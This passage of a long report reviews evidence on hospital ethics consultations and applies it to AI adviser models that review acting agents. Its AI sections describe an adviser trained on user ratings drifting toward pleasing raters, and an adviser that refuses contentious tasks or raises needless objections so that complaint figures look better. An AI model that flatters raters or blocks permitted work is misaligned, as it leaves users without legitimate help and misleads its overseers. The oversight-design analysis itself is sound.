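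Time can also matter to relatives. Nanavaty recalls having no answer when the mother of a dying young woman said, "We know she is dying. What is the hurry to withdraw care?"

Shorter stays save hospitals money. Schneiderman's team planned from the start to study costs. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists "estimated medical charges" among the first trial's outcomes. For the second trial, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Ethics consultations can reduce nonbeneficial treatments and costs among dying patients* reports that hospital costs for patients who died averaged $24,938 with consultation and $30,184 without. Costs did not differ among patients who survived. The researchers estimated that a hospital with 40 intensive care beds would save $157,380. But when Schildmann and colleagues combined these figures with Andereck's, they found almost no difference in cost.

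A hospital saves the same amount whether a patient wanted to stop treatment or was talked out of continuing, so savings don't show whether ethics consultation improved the patient's care. They may still be welcome, since the money may help another patient. Chen and colleagues cite researchers who would drop cost as a measure altogether because cutting costs is not a goal of ethics consultation.

Schildmann and colleagues suggest that future trials compare the care patients receive with their recorded wishes. This would address the ethical question much more directly, but such records are often missing. *Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,150 patients at a Taiwanese hospital that requires a consultation before staff withdraw life support. Only 50 had an advance directive, and 254 had expressed wishes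 about the end of life. Researchers would have had to rely on relatives to learn what most of the others wanted.

### What counts as agreement

Chen's result looks more relevant than a count of days because agreement is closer to what ethics consultants are trying to achieve. The Cochrane review reports the result as a risk ratio of 0.20, which is easy to misread. In the consultation group, 5 of 33 cases (15 percent) ended without agreement, compared with 22 of 29 (76 percent) in the usual-care group. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives 0.20, so the risk of *failing* to agree was 80 percent lower with consultation. The review misreports this as an 80 percent increase in the "risk" of more consensus. The share of cases that reached agreement was about three and a half times as high with consultation.

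That is a very large effect, but the researchers defined agreement differently in the two groups. With usual care, the family and the staff had to agree on an option. With consultation, it counted as agreement if somebody followed one of the options the consultant had called morally acceptable.

A consultant might say that the team may continue full treatment, continue treatment but not attempt resuscitation, or withdraw the ventilator. If the team chooses the second option and the patient's daughter still objects, the case counts as agreement under the definition in Chen's paper, but the same objection in the usual-care group would count as a failure to agree. The more options the consultant lists as acceptable, the easier it is for a case to count as agreement.

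The researchers also asked only staff, such as the patient's nurse or a junior doctor, whether the parties had agreed. Chen and colleagues reply that the staff did not know the researchers would use their answers to judge the service. But the staff knew which patients had seen a consultant, and a nurse may think a relative agrees when the relative has only stopped arguing.

*Outcomes of Ethics Consultations in Adult ICUs* (Au, Couillard and colleagues, 2018), a review of 16 studies, provides further support. Its pooled results on agreement gave an odds ratio of 4.09 in favour of consultation. If half of all disputes would end in agreement without a consultation, that ratio means about 80 percent would with one. But the confidence interval ran from 1.01, which is practically no effect, to 16.55.

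Even when people really agree, their decision can be wrong. A tired family may give in to the doctors, or a doctor may give in to a family that threatens to sue. Mrs. Ludford's relatives could have ended their dispute with the hospital at any time by accepting comfort care, but that would not have shown whether she would have wanted it.

### Satisfied doctors, less satisfied families

Most people who have been through an ethics consultation find it helpful. Across Schneiderman's two trials, 93 percent of staff and 86 percent of patients and relatives rated it that way, though about a quarter of the staff and 29 percent of the patients and relatives also found it stressful. In the larger trial, 81 percent of staff agreed with the decision that the parties reached, compared with 72 percent of families. Au and colleagues found similar results. In their study, 383 of 435 people called consultation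 helpful, while 113 of 431 reported stress or disagreed with the recommendations.

These ratings come only from people who had a consultation, so we can't tell how the same people would have felt without one. In Andereck's trial, both the consultation group and the usual-care group gave ratings, but of their care in general. Among patients and their surrogates, 74.8 percent of the consultation group gave a high rating, compared with 83.6 percent of the usual-care group. Among doctors and nurses, the figures were 86.1 percent with consultation and 81.4 percent with usual care. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the results don't support the idea that families are happier with consultation.

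Schildmann and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that consultations tend to happen in painful situations, which leave families unhappy whatever the consultant does. That may explain why families give lower ratings than staff, but it does not explain a difference between two groups that random assignment had made similar. The other is that a service provided by the hospital may lean towards satisfying the hospital's staff. The trial did not test this, and the difference may be due to chance.

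It is also unclear why participants are satisfied. Chen and colleagues note that a doctor may like a consultation because the consultant adopted the doctor's own plan. A family may dislike an excellent one because the decision went against them. *Conflict in intensive care units* (Jabaley, Brummell and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people are more satisfied when a process is fair and respectful, even if they disagree with the outcome. A low rating from a family might therefore be a useful sign that nobody listened to them, but it can't show whether the patient received the right care.

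### Why two reviews of the same question differ

Au and colleagues concluded that ethics consultation shortens intensive care by about 4.7 days and increases the satisfaction of families and staff. A year later, a Cochrane review by Schildmann and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell whether it works. The conclusions differ mainly because Au and colleagues pooled a wider range of research, while Schildmann and colleagues accepted only controlled studies and downgraded the evidence even from those.

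The Cochrane team judged the risk of bias in the four trials to be moderate or high. Only one trial described how it randomised patients. Andereck and colleagues registered three outcomes in advance but measured eleven, and two of the trials never reported some of the outcomes they measured. Staff and families inevitably knew who was seeing a consultant. The team rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for every result it assessed. The review gives the total number of patients as 1,165, although the trials' own figures add up to fewer than 1,100.

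More importantly, the trials had almost no data on the four main outcomes that Schildmann and colleagues had chosen before starting their review: conflict over decisions, moral distress (the strain staff feel when something prevents them from acting on their values), patients' involvement in decisions, and quality of life. The reviewers counted 41 different outcomes in the four trials, but none measured moral distress, involvement or quality of life. The only data on conflict over decisions came from Chen's indirect measure of agreement.

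Other kinds of research do not fill the gap. *Clinical ethics consultations* (Bell, Salis and colleagues, 2022), a review that maps what researchers have measured, included 48 studies from all areas of health care. The consultations ranged from a single consultant at the bedside to group discussions among staff. Some researchers measured satisfaction or usefulness, others whether the consultation clarified the problem, and others the length of stay, cost or changes in treatment. Few used a validated questionnaire. The categories also overlap. For example, a doctor's statement that a consultation was useful for clarifying the issues could count as evidence of quality or of a good process.

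Of the 48 studies, 29 focused on health professionals, seven on patients and one on relatives. The remaining 11 combined two or more of these groups. So researchers know far more about how consultation seems to health professionals, who usually ask for it, than about how it affects patients.

Better questionnaires will not settle what counts as an ethical outcome. Chen and colleagues describe a proposal from the 1990s to judge consultation by four results: satisfaction, education, the resolution of conflict, and "ethicality", or whether the outcome was ethical. By 2014, nobody had reported an instrument for measuring ethicality. Researchers would have to say which decisions are right before they could build one, and ethics consultants exist because people disagree about that.

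Au and colleagues propose measuring the process instead. For instance, a hospital could check whether the consultant spoke to the family and recorded the reasoning. This is practical, and a poor process is a good reason to distrust a result, but a consultant can follow every step and still give bad advice. Bell and colleagues believe researchers can defend some outcomes despite the disagreement about values. They argue that a result is easier to defend if it fits the patient's lasting values or prevents a harm, such as pain, that patients and doctors both want to avoid. This test would not settle every case, but it would be better than counting days.

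### Research from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have not closed the gap. *Effects of ethics communication in health care*, by Brännström, Isaksson and Fischer Grönlund (2025), did measure moral distress. The researchers randomly assigned nine wards at a Swedish university hospital either to hold a monthly discussion of an ethically difficult case for six months or to carry on as before. Trained staff led the discussions, which began with telling the story of the case and ended with choosing what to do.

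The discussions did not reduce moral distress. On a scale from 0 to 432, the average fell from 72 to 67 in the wards with discussions and stayed at about 65 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Distress was already low, which left little room for improvement. After six months, staff in the discussion wards rated their ward's ethical climate at 44 points out of 60, compared with 37 in the other wards. But only 58 people completed all the questionnaires, fewer than the researchers had planned, and with so few wards, a change of manager in one or two of them could have produced a similar difference. The study also tested discussion among staff rather than advice on a patient's case, and it did not measure what happened to patients.

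*The VALUE Study* (Masilla, Corsano and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 28 staff who had used the ethics service at the Gemelli hospital in Rome. All said it had a positive effect on care, and 71 percent mentioned emotional support. The researchers avoided asking directly about satisfaction, because people might hesitate to criticise the service face to face. Half brought it up anyway, and all of those were fully satisfied.

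The university department that runs the service also carried out the study, and the researchers did not interview patients or relatives. One interviewee had wanted help "in making the family more aware" of the situation and in getting them to accept that they might face a decision about withdrawing treatment, which suggests why staff might be pleased. The family may have been grateful for such a conversation or felt pushed by it. Masilla and colleagues themselves warn against using staff satisfaction as the main test, especially when staff are in conflict with the consultant or the patient.

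Staff elsewhere are less enthusiastic. In a survey of German hospices and palliative care teams, *Relevance of clinical ethics support services in specialized outpatient palliative care teams* (2026), staff called ethics consultation highly useful but were only moderately satisfied with the services they had, which they used fewer than five times a year.

At the Taiwanese hospital that Lin and colleagues studied, the average time on a ventilator among patients with neurological illness fell from 22 days in 2013–2014 to 15 days in 2018–2020. But every patient in the study had a consultation, so the fall might equally reflect better medicine or changing attitudes to the end of life.

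Much of the evidence therefore still comes from the old trials. *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients*, a 2026 meta-analysis, includes the larger Schneiderman trial and Andereck's, and groups both with palliative care consultations.

### Measuring the success of an AI adviser

None of these studies involves AI, so any lesson for adviser models is an inference. The most direct lesson is that user approval, agreement and lower cost do not show that an adviser has improved decisions. A developer could easily measure all three, since software can log ratings, record whether the acting model followed the advice, and add up the cost of each task.

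The daughter who wants an AI agent to send her father messages in his dead wife's name may give the agent five stars if the adviser model supports her plan. If the adviser raises doubts and the agent hesitates, she may be annoyed. Either way, her rating is weak evidence of whether her father was comforted or harmed, and he will not rate the agent himself. Approval is a riskier measure in AI than in a hospital because a developer can train a model on its ratings. A consultant who likes being popular may drift towards pleasing doctors, but training an adviser model on approval would systematically push it towards pleasing whoever rates it.

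Agreement between models is also weaker evidence that the advice helped. A doctor and a family usually start from different experiences and interests, so reaching agreement takes some work. An adviser model and an acting model built by the same developer may agree from the outset because they share the same mistake. And if success means that the acting model followed one of the adviser's suggestions, as in Chen's definition, an adviser can score well by suggesting almost everything.

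Measuring cost has the same problem as counting only the patients who died. Suppose a developer measures complaints per completed task. Without an adviser, an agent completes 100 tasks, 20 of them ethically contentious. Users complain about 10 of the contentious tasks and 4 of the others, for a rate of 14 per 100. With an adviser, the agent refuses all 20 contentious tasks and does the rest as before. The rate drops to 4 complaints in 80 tasks, or 5 per 100, and the agent costs less to run because it does less work. But the advice has not improved any of the completed tasks, and some of the users the agent refused may have had good reasons for asking. To see this, the developer would have to count every request, including the refused ones.

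Developers can rerun a case to compare an acting model's decisions with and without advice. This avoids the small numbers and unequal groups that make the hospital trials hard to interpret. But the comparison shows only that the advice stopped the agent from sending the father his wife's message, and someone still has to judge whether that was better for him.

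## Who asks for advice, who is heard, and is the advice followed?

In most American hospitals, people rarely start an ethics consultation. The best figures come from a national survey by Fox and colleagues. They oversampled large hospitals in their sample of 600 and weighted the answers to correct for this. Between March 2017 and September 2018, a research assistant telephoned the hospitals, asked for the person most active in ethics consultation, and invited that person to answer up to 105 questions. The response rate was 77.1 percent.

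Caseloads varied widely around the median of three a year. In the year before the survey, 14 percent of services handled no cases and two-thirds handled six or fewer, while 7 percent handled more than 60. The estimated national total had almost doubled from the 35,000 cases in a similar survey in 2000. The median stayed at three because nearly all the growth was in hospitals with 400 beds or more.

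These numbers may be too high. Informants probably answered mostly from memory, and in 79 hospitals the researchers could not confirm who the right informant was, usually because that person never replied. A service that nobody uses is also harder to reach by telephone, which could have inflated the numbers further.

### Who may ask and who is told

According to the informants, every hospital with an active service lets anyone involved in a case request a consultation. In 2000, 24 percent of services first required permission from the patient or surrogate, and 9 percent required it from the attending physician. By 2018 those figures had fallen to 0.2 and 2.4 percent.

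Services have also become less likely to require notice before a consultation. Only 25.3 percent require that the patient or surrogate be notified, down from 59 percent in 2000, and 55.1 percent require that the attending physician be notified, down from 76 percent. Some consultants surely tell families without a rule, but in most hospitals, staff may start a consultation about a man's life support without telling his wife. A service might reasonably want to avoid alarming a family over a question that takes five minutes to answer. It might also want to avoid delay, but that would be just as good a reason not to require notice to the attending physician, which more than twice as many services require.

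Consultants also hear more from staff. They talk individually with clinicians more often than with patients or relatives. Group meetings often or always include clinical staff at 67 percent of services, relatives at 46 percent, and the patient at 31 percent. Illness explains some of the patients' absence. In *Clinical ethics and the quality initiative* (2008), a pilot study of ethics consultations, 90.6 percent of the patients lacked the capacity to make decisions. But illness does not explain why relatives are often left out. If the chart describes a daughter as "unrealistic", a consultant who never meets her may not find out that nobody has explained the prognosis to her.

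Some people may request ethics consultations more often than others even when the service is formally open to everyone. Swetz, Crowley and colleagues found in *Report of 255 clinical ethics consultations and review of the literature* that physicians requested 68 percent of the consultations at the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, between 1995 and 2005.

### Why staff do not ask

One possible reason is fear. A nurse who requests a consultation may be questioning the plan of a doctor she has to work with the next day, and in over half of hospitals the rules ensure that the doctor finds out.

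*Does fear of retaliation deter requests for ethics consultation?* (2007) reports a survey of 1,215 nurses and social workers in four US states. Of the 602 who had access to an ethics service, 17 (2.8 percent) had suffered retaliation for requesting a consultation and 55 (9.1 percent) had seen it happen to colleagues. Another 182 (30.2 percent) had no experience of it but considered it a realistic fear. About half did not think it was a problem. The 602 presumably include many people who had never asked for a consultation, so the risk for those who did ask was probably higher than 2.8 percent.

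The researchers concluded that fear was not associated with fewer requests, but their data are too imprecise to show whether fear deters many requests or none. Greater fear was associated with 36 percent lower odds of requesting a consultation, with a margin of error from 78 percent lower to 89 percent higher.

Staff faced more ordinary obstacles at the University of California, San Diego, where any of them can page an ethics consultant at any hour. For *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests*, Cederquist, LaBuzetta and colleagues (2021) sent a survey to about 3,800 doctors, nurses and advanced practitioners, and received 295 replies. Among those who replied, 92 percent of doctors and 85 percent of nurses had faced an ethical dilemma with a patient, but only 51 percent of doctors and 35 percent of nurses had ever requested a consultation. With so few replies, the percentages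 are a poor guide to the whole staff, but the reasons people gave are more useful.

A third of the doctors who had never requested a consultation did not know the service existed, although most respondents had worked there for more than five years. Among nurses, 31 percent did not know how to contact it. Eleven of 65 nurses (17 percent) had held back from requesting a consultation because they felt the attending physician would not agree, even though they did not need the physician's agreement. Two of 73 doctors had held back for the same reason. One nurse wrote that ethics is "powerless in the face of powerful surgeons".

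The most common reason among doctors, at 41 percent, was that they had never felt the need for help. This answer is hard to interpret because a staff survey cannot count dilemmas that nobody noticed. Some of these doctors may have handled their dilemmas well, and others, as Cederquist and colleagues suggest, may have failed to recognise that they needed help.

Some clinicians know the ethics consultation service well but avoid it. Kusterbeck (2025), in *Ethicists Can Counter Clinicians' Perceptions of Consults as Unhelpful*, reports on a study based on interviews with 113 clinicians at three academic medical centres about end-of-life decisions. Those who saw little use in ethics committees complained that consultations took too much time and might not produce a clear way forward, and that the recommendations could not be enforced. For example, a clinician could resuscitate a patient even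 if the committee supported a do-not-resuscitate order. Ethicists told Kusterbeck that some staff also suspect colleagues of calling the service to get them into trouble.

These obstacles call for different remedies. Better publicity would help the San Diego staff who did not know whom to page. People who would rather not draw attention to themselves could use a service like the one at Strong Memorial Hospital in Rochester, New York. The University of Rochester Medical Center's *Ethics Consult Trends Reveal the Best Targets for Education* reports that the hospital takes non-urgent questions online and shares them, with the answers, without naming anyone. Neither remedy helps much when nobody has recognised a patient's problem.

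### Looking for cases and requiring consultation

Hospitals can rely less on requests by sending ethicists to look for cases (proactive consultation) or by requiring consultation in certain situations.

The evidence for proactive consultation is mixed. Visiting every long-stay patient made no measurable difference in Andereck's trial, while Schneiderman's larger trial, which concentrated on conflicts, had better results. Bell and colleagues also describe a study in which patients who received proactive consultation scored higher on communication than two comparison groups. The researchers calculated this score by giving a point each time certain items appeared in the medical record, such as an order not to resuscitate or a request for a chaplain. The score therefore measures what staff wrote down, and they may have written more because an ethicist was visiting.

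A good search needs criteria for choosing patients. *The Effect of Proactive Clinical Ethics Consultations on End-of-life Care*, a registered study by Kaohsiung Medical University in Taiwan, is meant to develop some. According to the trial database MedPath, its outcomes include days in hospital, days of life-sustaining treatment and satisfaction, so, as with earlier trials, it may be hard to tell whether decisions improved.

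Where consultation is mandatory, staff do not choose whether to ask for advice. *The Wide Variability in Ethics Consult Mandates* reports that 18 of 36 leading US teaching hospitals required consultation in some situations. The most common situations were a family's request for treatment that may be inappropriate, and decisions for patients who could not decide for themselves and had no one to represent them. Only 67 percent of the 18 hospitals had a written policy.

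David Hwang, a neurologist who worked on the analysis, argues that a rule on when to call the ethics service would be fairer, because without one, what happens depends on which doctor is on duty. Suppose a family wants aggressive treatment after a devastating brain injury and the doctors disagree. One doctor might call the service at once, while another might decide that treatment is not an option and leave the family to consider going to court. James Kirkpatrick, of the University of Washington, adds that consultants sometimes answer "a question that was not asked but should have been asked".

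Kirkpatrick also sees arguments against mandatory consultation. Hospitals generally let doctors judge when to consult other specialists, and he thinks it makes little sense to standardise ethics more than heart scans. Consultations may become less personal when they are routine, and doctors who resent them may see ethicists as police. These objections are strongest when a mandate is broad. At the University of Vermont Medical Center, ethicists drafted a narrow rule for abortions at 22 weeks or later, and asked clinicians for their views while doing so, so that staff would find the reasons for it convincing.

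The Taiwanese hospital that Lin and colleagues studied has one of the best documented mandates. Since 2013 it has required an ethics consultation for every withdrawal of life support. A doctor, a nurse practitioner, a social worker and a psychologist visit the patient, speak to the clinical team and arrange a meeting with the family. Between 2013–2014 and 2018–2020, the share of consultations that involved a conflict between family and staff fell from 59.3 to 40.1 percent among patients with neurological illness and from 44.6 to 30.6 percent among other patients.

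Lin and colleagues credit the policy for the lower rate of conflict, but the number of consultations also rose every year. If 30 of 50 consultations involve a conflict and the rule then adds 25 without one, the rate falls from 60 to 40 percent even though the number of conflicts hasn't changed. The consultation team also decided what counted as a conflict. *Impacts of mandatory clinical ethics consultation on resource utilization and ethical conflicts* (2025) compares medical and surgical intensive care. The comparison may help a hospital fit its rule to each unit, but it can't by itself show what would have happened without a rule.

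A mandate also leaves some cases out. The Taiwanese rule does not apply when a patient's doctors and family agree to continue treatment that the patient would have refused.

### Is the advice followed?

The available records suggest that staff usually follow an ethics consultant's advice. In one of the studies that Bell and colleagues reviewed, staff carried out 89.7 to 100 percent of recommendations, depending on the kind of unit. In another, staff followed the advice in every case except one, in which the patient died before the consultation was complete. In a third, doctors wrote 12 of the 13 do-not-resuscitate orders that consultants recommended.

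These studies are small and based largely on patients' charts, and they provide little evidence of the consultants' influence. In the first, between 90.8 and 96.5 percent of consultations ended with the participants agreeing on the recommendation. When a consultant writes down what a meeting has just agreed, people would be expected to follow it. Advice that endorses the doctor's existing plan also counts as followed, even though it changes nothing. In one survey, only 32 percent of respondents said the consultation had changed the patient's plan of care.

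In another study in the review, respondents said that 18 consultations had changed the patient's treatment considerably, 16 slightly and 10 not at all. The charts showed that consultants had mostly persuaded doctors to withhold life support they had planned to give. In seven cases, they had persuaded doctors to give life support they had not planned to give.

Staff may not agree on whether the advice was followed. In San Diego, 92.6 percent of doctors thought the team had acted on the consultant's recommendations, but only 73.2 percent of nurses did. The paper gives the same two figures for whether the consultation was timely, evidently a copying mistake, but the significance test it reports for acting on the advice matches them. The two groups may have had different cases in mind, or doctors may remember agreeing to a recommendation while nurses remember what happened at the bedside afterwards.

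*Evaluating the effectiveness of clinical ethics committees*, a systematic review, lists seven studies in which committee members rated the impact of their own work. Doctors who expect to ignore the advice also have little reason to ask for it, so the high rates at which advice is followed come partly from people who were willing to listen. A hospital that made consultation mandatory might not match those rates.

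### An AI model has to notice the problem first

Some of the obstacles that keep hospital staff from asking for advice would matter less for an AI system, though this is an inference, since none of the hospital studies looked at AI. A developer can tell an acting model about the adviser in its instructions, and there is no surgeon to intimidate the model. But a model that decides when to call an adviser will not call about a problem it has not detected.

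*Discerning What Matters* (2025) defines "moral sensitivity" as the ability to pick out what matters morally from noisy, unfiltered information. Most tests of models' ethics don't measure this ability, because they present short, tidy dilemmas in which the test writer has already picked out the morally relevant details.

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested moral sensitivity with 1,000 short cases. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list each case's morally relevant features. They then added material that should make no moral difference, such as an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an old chat, and asked again. A program scored how similar the two lists were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum.

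The average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with about 0.61 for lists from unrelated cases, so the models were finding much the same features with and without the clutter, even though they often listed more or fewer of them. This is encouraging, but Kilov and colleagues point out that a model giving the same stock answer to every case would also look stable. More importantly for an adviser, the researchers told the models to look for moral features, and an agent scheduling a month of messages gets no such hint. They also warn against drawing conclusions about moral competence in practice from this kind of analysis.

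### Two summaries of one case

Even if the acting model notices a problem and asks for advice, the adviser may know only what the acting model tells it. Ann Munro Heesters, an ethicist interviewed by Kusterbeck, says that many hospital cases are not mainly about the issue the requester presents. Hospital consultants can discover the main issue by reading the chart and meeting the patient.

Take the daughter who wants an agent to message her father, who has dementia, in his dead wife's name. Suppose the agent has read the family's emails and writes this summary for an adviser:

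"The user cares for her father, who has dementia. Every evening he becomes distressed and asks for his wife. When the family tells him she has died, he grieves as if for the first time. The user wants to send him a short goodnight message in his wife's name so he can sleep."

From the same emails, the agent could have written:

Under a proposed plan, a man with dementia would receive a message every evening from someone posing as his dead wife. When he was first diagnosed, he asked his children never to lie to him. His son objects, but nobody has asked the father what he wants.

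Both summaries are accurate, but the first leaves out the father's request and the son's objection, and the second leaves out the father's distress and what happens when the family tells him the truth. An adviser given the first might suggest gentler wording, while one given the second might advise against sending anything. An agent asked to write the messages may well produce something like the first, without meaning to mislead, because those are the facts it needed for the task.

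Models' moral judgments do change with how a story is told. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge who was at fault in 2,939 personal conflicts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They then rewrote each story without changing the conflict and asked again. Small edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5 percent of verdicts, about as many as changed when the same model judged the same text twice. Changing the point of view, such as by retelling the story in the third person, changed 24.3 percent.

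The effect of changing a single sentence can be hard to predict. In one story, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models first said no one was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him.

The wording of the developer's question matters too. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for a verdict from a fixed list, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2 percent of cases. When given only the story and no instructions, they did so in 9.2 percent and tended to offer support and practical advice. Even models that reason at length before answering changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may be more consistent.

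Other research supports this. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite work by Cheng and colleagues in which models endorsed both sides in nearly half of cases when given the same conflict from opposing sides. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), models judged differently when told to imagine being one of the people in the dispute. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that large models often overreact to particular words, yet keep the same judgment in situations where people change theirs considerably. An adviser with that weakness might react to the word "posing" in the second summary and give too little weight to the son's objection.

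The obvious remedy is to let the adviser read the emails and ask the daughter questions. But this exposes more of the family's private life to another program, costs more, and gives an attacker more places to hide instructions. That is why some systems that review an AI's actions beforehand are given so little information.

An easier check is to write one summary from the daughter's side and another from the father's, and see whether the advice changes. If it does, the adviser should get the original material, or a person should look at the case. Asking the adviser about the same summary several times may also help, since van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts that varied between identical runs were also more likely to change when they rewrote the story. We learn less if the advice matches, because both summaries might leave out the son.

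### Automatic triggers and false alarms

Hospitals require consultation for patients who have no one to speak for them. A developer could similarly have a program call the adviser whenever a task has certain features, rather than rely on the acting model to notice problems. The program might call the adviser when an action affects someone other than the user who cannot be asked, or when a message goes out in another person's name, and either rule would cover the daughter's request.

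Automatic triggers can catch more serious problems, but they also raise more false alarms. In an invented example, an agent handles 10,000 tasks, of which 100 raise a serious moral problem. Without a trigger, the agent asks for advice on 40 of these and on 60 harmless tasks. An automatic trigger catches 90 of the 100 but also goes off for 5 percent of the harmless tasks, which is 495 false alarms.

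| When the adviser is called | Consultations | Serious problems that reach it | Extra consultations per extra problem, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent asks | 100 | 40 | – |
| When a trigger goes off | 585 | 90 | About 10 |
| For every task | 10,000 | 100 | About 940 |

The San Diego service handles about 115 consultations a year, so 585 would take it about five years. A model may need very few resources for 585 short consultations, so a developer can set a much more sensitive trigger for consultation than a hospital can.

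Bad advice does harm even if each consultation uses few resources. If the adviser wrongly objects to one in ten of the harmless tasks it sees, the trigger produces about 50 needless objections, as many as the extra problems it catches. Consulting on every task produces about 990. Users would face refusals and delays on ordinary requests, and an acting model that can reject advice might learn to reject most of it. How far to extend a trigger therefore depends more on how often the adviser wrongly objects to harmless tasks than on the resources each consultation uses.

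A trigger also misses cases its designers did not think of, so the acting model should still be able to ask for advice. Perhaps the people affected should be able to ask too. Relatives can request a consultation in any hospital with an active service, but in the AI designs described earlier, only the acting model or a rule can start one, so the father's son could not. To estimate how many cases both the trigger and the acting model miss, a developer could send the adviser a small random sample of the tasks that neither had flagged, and have people review the ones the adviser finds concerning.

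## Do ethics consultants protect the hospital that employs them?

In the Ludford case, the family refused to meet anyone connected with the ethics committee because several of the hospital's physicians sat on it. They worried about institutional capture, in which an adviser's judgment favours the organisation that appoints or pays the adviser. Judges have criticised a few committees for this, and surveys show that many committees include lawyers and administrators. But most of the case against committees rests on legal argument and on disputes that reached the courts or the newspapers, so it does not show how often capture changes what happens to a patient.

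### Pope's argument

Pope (2009) notes in *Multi-Institutional Healthcare Ethics Committees* that most, and often all, members of a hospital's ethics committee work directly or indirectly for that hospital, and that some committees now decide disputes as well as advise on them. He argues that the more power a committee has, the fairer its procedures must be, and that whoever decides whether a patient's treatment continues should be neutral. A hospital's committee is not neutral when the hospital has a stake in the outcome. Many committees also lack training, a range of outlooks and settled procedures.

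Pope concludes that the committees' decisions run four risks, which he takes from the law professor Nan Hunter. A corrupt decision is made out of self-interest, for example because the hospital is losing money on the patient. A biased decision is unfair to certain people, such as patients of one race. A careless decision comes from poor training, as when members misapply the test for whether a patient can decide for herself. An arbitrary decision ignores proper procedure, as when nobody gathers the relevant facts. Corruption depends most directly on who employs the members, while a committee of outsiders could be just as careless.

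The premise about power is true of only some committees. In 1984 the law professor John Robertson classified committees by whether anyone has to consult them and whether anyone has to follow their advice. *The Growing Power of Healthcare Ethics Committees Heightens Due Process Concerns* (Pope, 2014) uses this scheme to describe how committees have gained power. The table sorts some of Pope's examples.

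| | Following the advice is optional | The committee's decision binds |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting is optional | Most hospital committees | Texas: a doctor may ask the committee to settle a dispute over life support |
| Consulting is required | New York: two practitioners cannot agree whether a patient is able to decide | Florida: doctors want to end life support for a patient in a persistent vegetative state who has no one to speak for them |

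Even when a committee can only advise, a family may mistake its advice for an order. Pope describes a case in Montreal in which the parents and doctors of Phebe Mantha, a severely disabled girl, agreed to end her life support. The ethics committee disagreed, and the parents gave way because they thought they needed its permission. Phebe later went home, where she needed substantial medical support, and her parents sued the hospital for $3.5 million because nobody had told them that the committee could only advise.

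Other families know that they may reject the advice, but they cannot afford a lawyer. If a family does go to court, the judge may defer to the committee. In 2013 the Minnesota Court of Appeals held that judges need not oversee a guardian's decision to end life support if an ethics committee has agreed with the physicians' plan. The state's supreme court then agreed to review the ruling.

These premises support Pope's claim that committees are at risk of corruption. He sometimes goes further and calls their decisions "often corrupt", a claim that would need evidence about the decisions themselves. In the 2014 article, he says he is not offering a "knock-down, drag-out argument" against committees' objectivity, because his main aim is to show that their power has grown.

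### How a hospital could influence its consultants

A hospital could most obviously influence its ethics consultants through pay and job security. Pope quotes the scholar Giles Scofield, who asks of ethics consultants, "What group do they least wish to offend?" Staff who request a consultation sometimes fear retaliation, and a consultant who gives unwelcome advice may fear it too. But Pope concedes that most committee members have no direct, substantial financial interest in the hospital. A nurse on the committee earns the same salary whether or not a patient stays on a ventilator. If her job influences her advice, it is probably through loyalty or worry about her career.

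Such pressure is fairly common among medical staff. In the survey described in *Potential Conflicts of Interest Arising from Dualism of Loyalty*, 26.1 percent of about 1,065 respondents said a manager had asked them to save the institution's resources at the expense of treatment a patient needed. One in ten said they had had to put their employer's interests ahead of their patients'. The respondents were medical professionals describing their own work, so the figures do not show whether an ethics consultant would give in to similar pressure. The pressure on consultants probably also varies between hospitals, because the staffing and roles of ethics services differ widely, as *It's Worth What You Can Sell It for* notes.

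A hospital may never need to pressure its ethics advisers if it chooses agreeable ones. Hawaii's law defines an ethics committee as one that the hospital's administrative staff appoint. Administrators who prefer cautious, agreeable colleagues can fill a committee with them without discussing a case. Whom the committee reports to also matters. Pope notes that a committee that reports to the senior doctors may hesitate to question a physician, while one that reports to the administration may think too much like a risk manager, whose job is to protect the hospital from lawsuits and losses.

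Some committees include hospital management. Hoffmann and Tarzian report in *The role and legal status of health care ethics committees* that Maryland requires at least four members: a physician, a nurse, a social worker, and the hospital's chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Management therefore has a quarter of the seats on the smallest committee the law allows. Hoffmann and Tarzian also cite a critic who found that the hospital's lawyer chaired some committees.

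Published figures differ on how many ethics committees include a lawyer. According to Hoffmann and Tarzian, fewer than half the committees in a survey of Maryland, Virginia and the District of Columbia did. Pope gives 86 percent, apparently from the same survey, so his figure may cover only one of the three places. He also reports that 72 percent of committees in the survey said legal consequences significantly influenced them. This is one of the few measurements that bear on capture, but it is ambiguous, because a committee that worries about the law may be shielding the hospital or making sure that doctors respect a patient's legal right to refuse treatment.

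Consultants who also treat patients have a further conflict, because they may have to judge the work of a colleague or a superior. Pope describes a committee that approved taking skin from a six-year-old girl to treat her badly burned sister. The only surgeon on the committee directly supervised the burned girl's surgeon. Consultants also have more reason to stay on good terms with doctors, who use the ethics service repeatedly, than with families, most of whom use it only once.

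A review that Hoffmann and Tarzian cite found that physician-led consultations tend to focus on clinical issues and on supporting the physicians. Patients and relatives are more likely to take part when a non-physician ethicist leads. Training could explain this difference as easily as loyalty could, since doctors are used to thinking about clinical questions.

The hospital can also influence consultants by how it measures their success. If it judges them by how many days in intensive care they save, consultants who want to keep their budget have a reason to favour ending treatment, even if nobody asks them to.

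### Six responses to a conflict of interest

*Conflicts of interest in clinical ethics consults* (2020) offers consultants practical guidance. It sorts conflicts into four categories: the type of consultation, the composition of the team, dual clinical roles, and other concerns. A consultant can respond in six ways:

- take no action
- disclose the conflict and carry on
- get a second opinion
- refer the case to another ethics consultant
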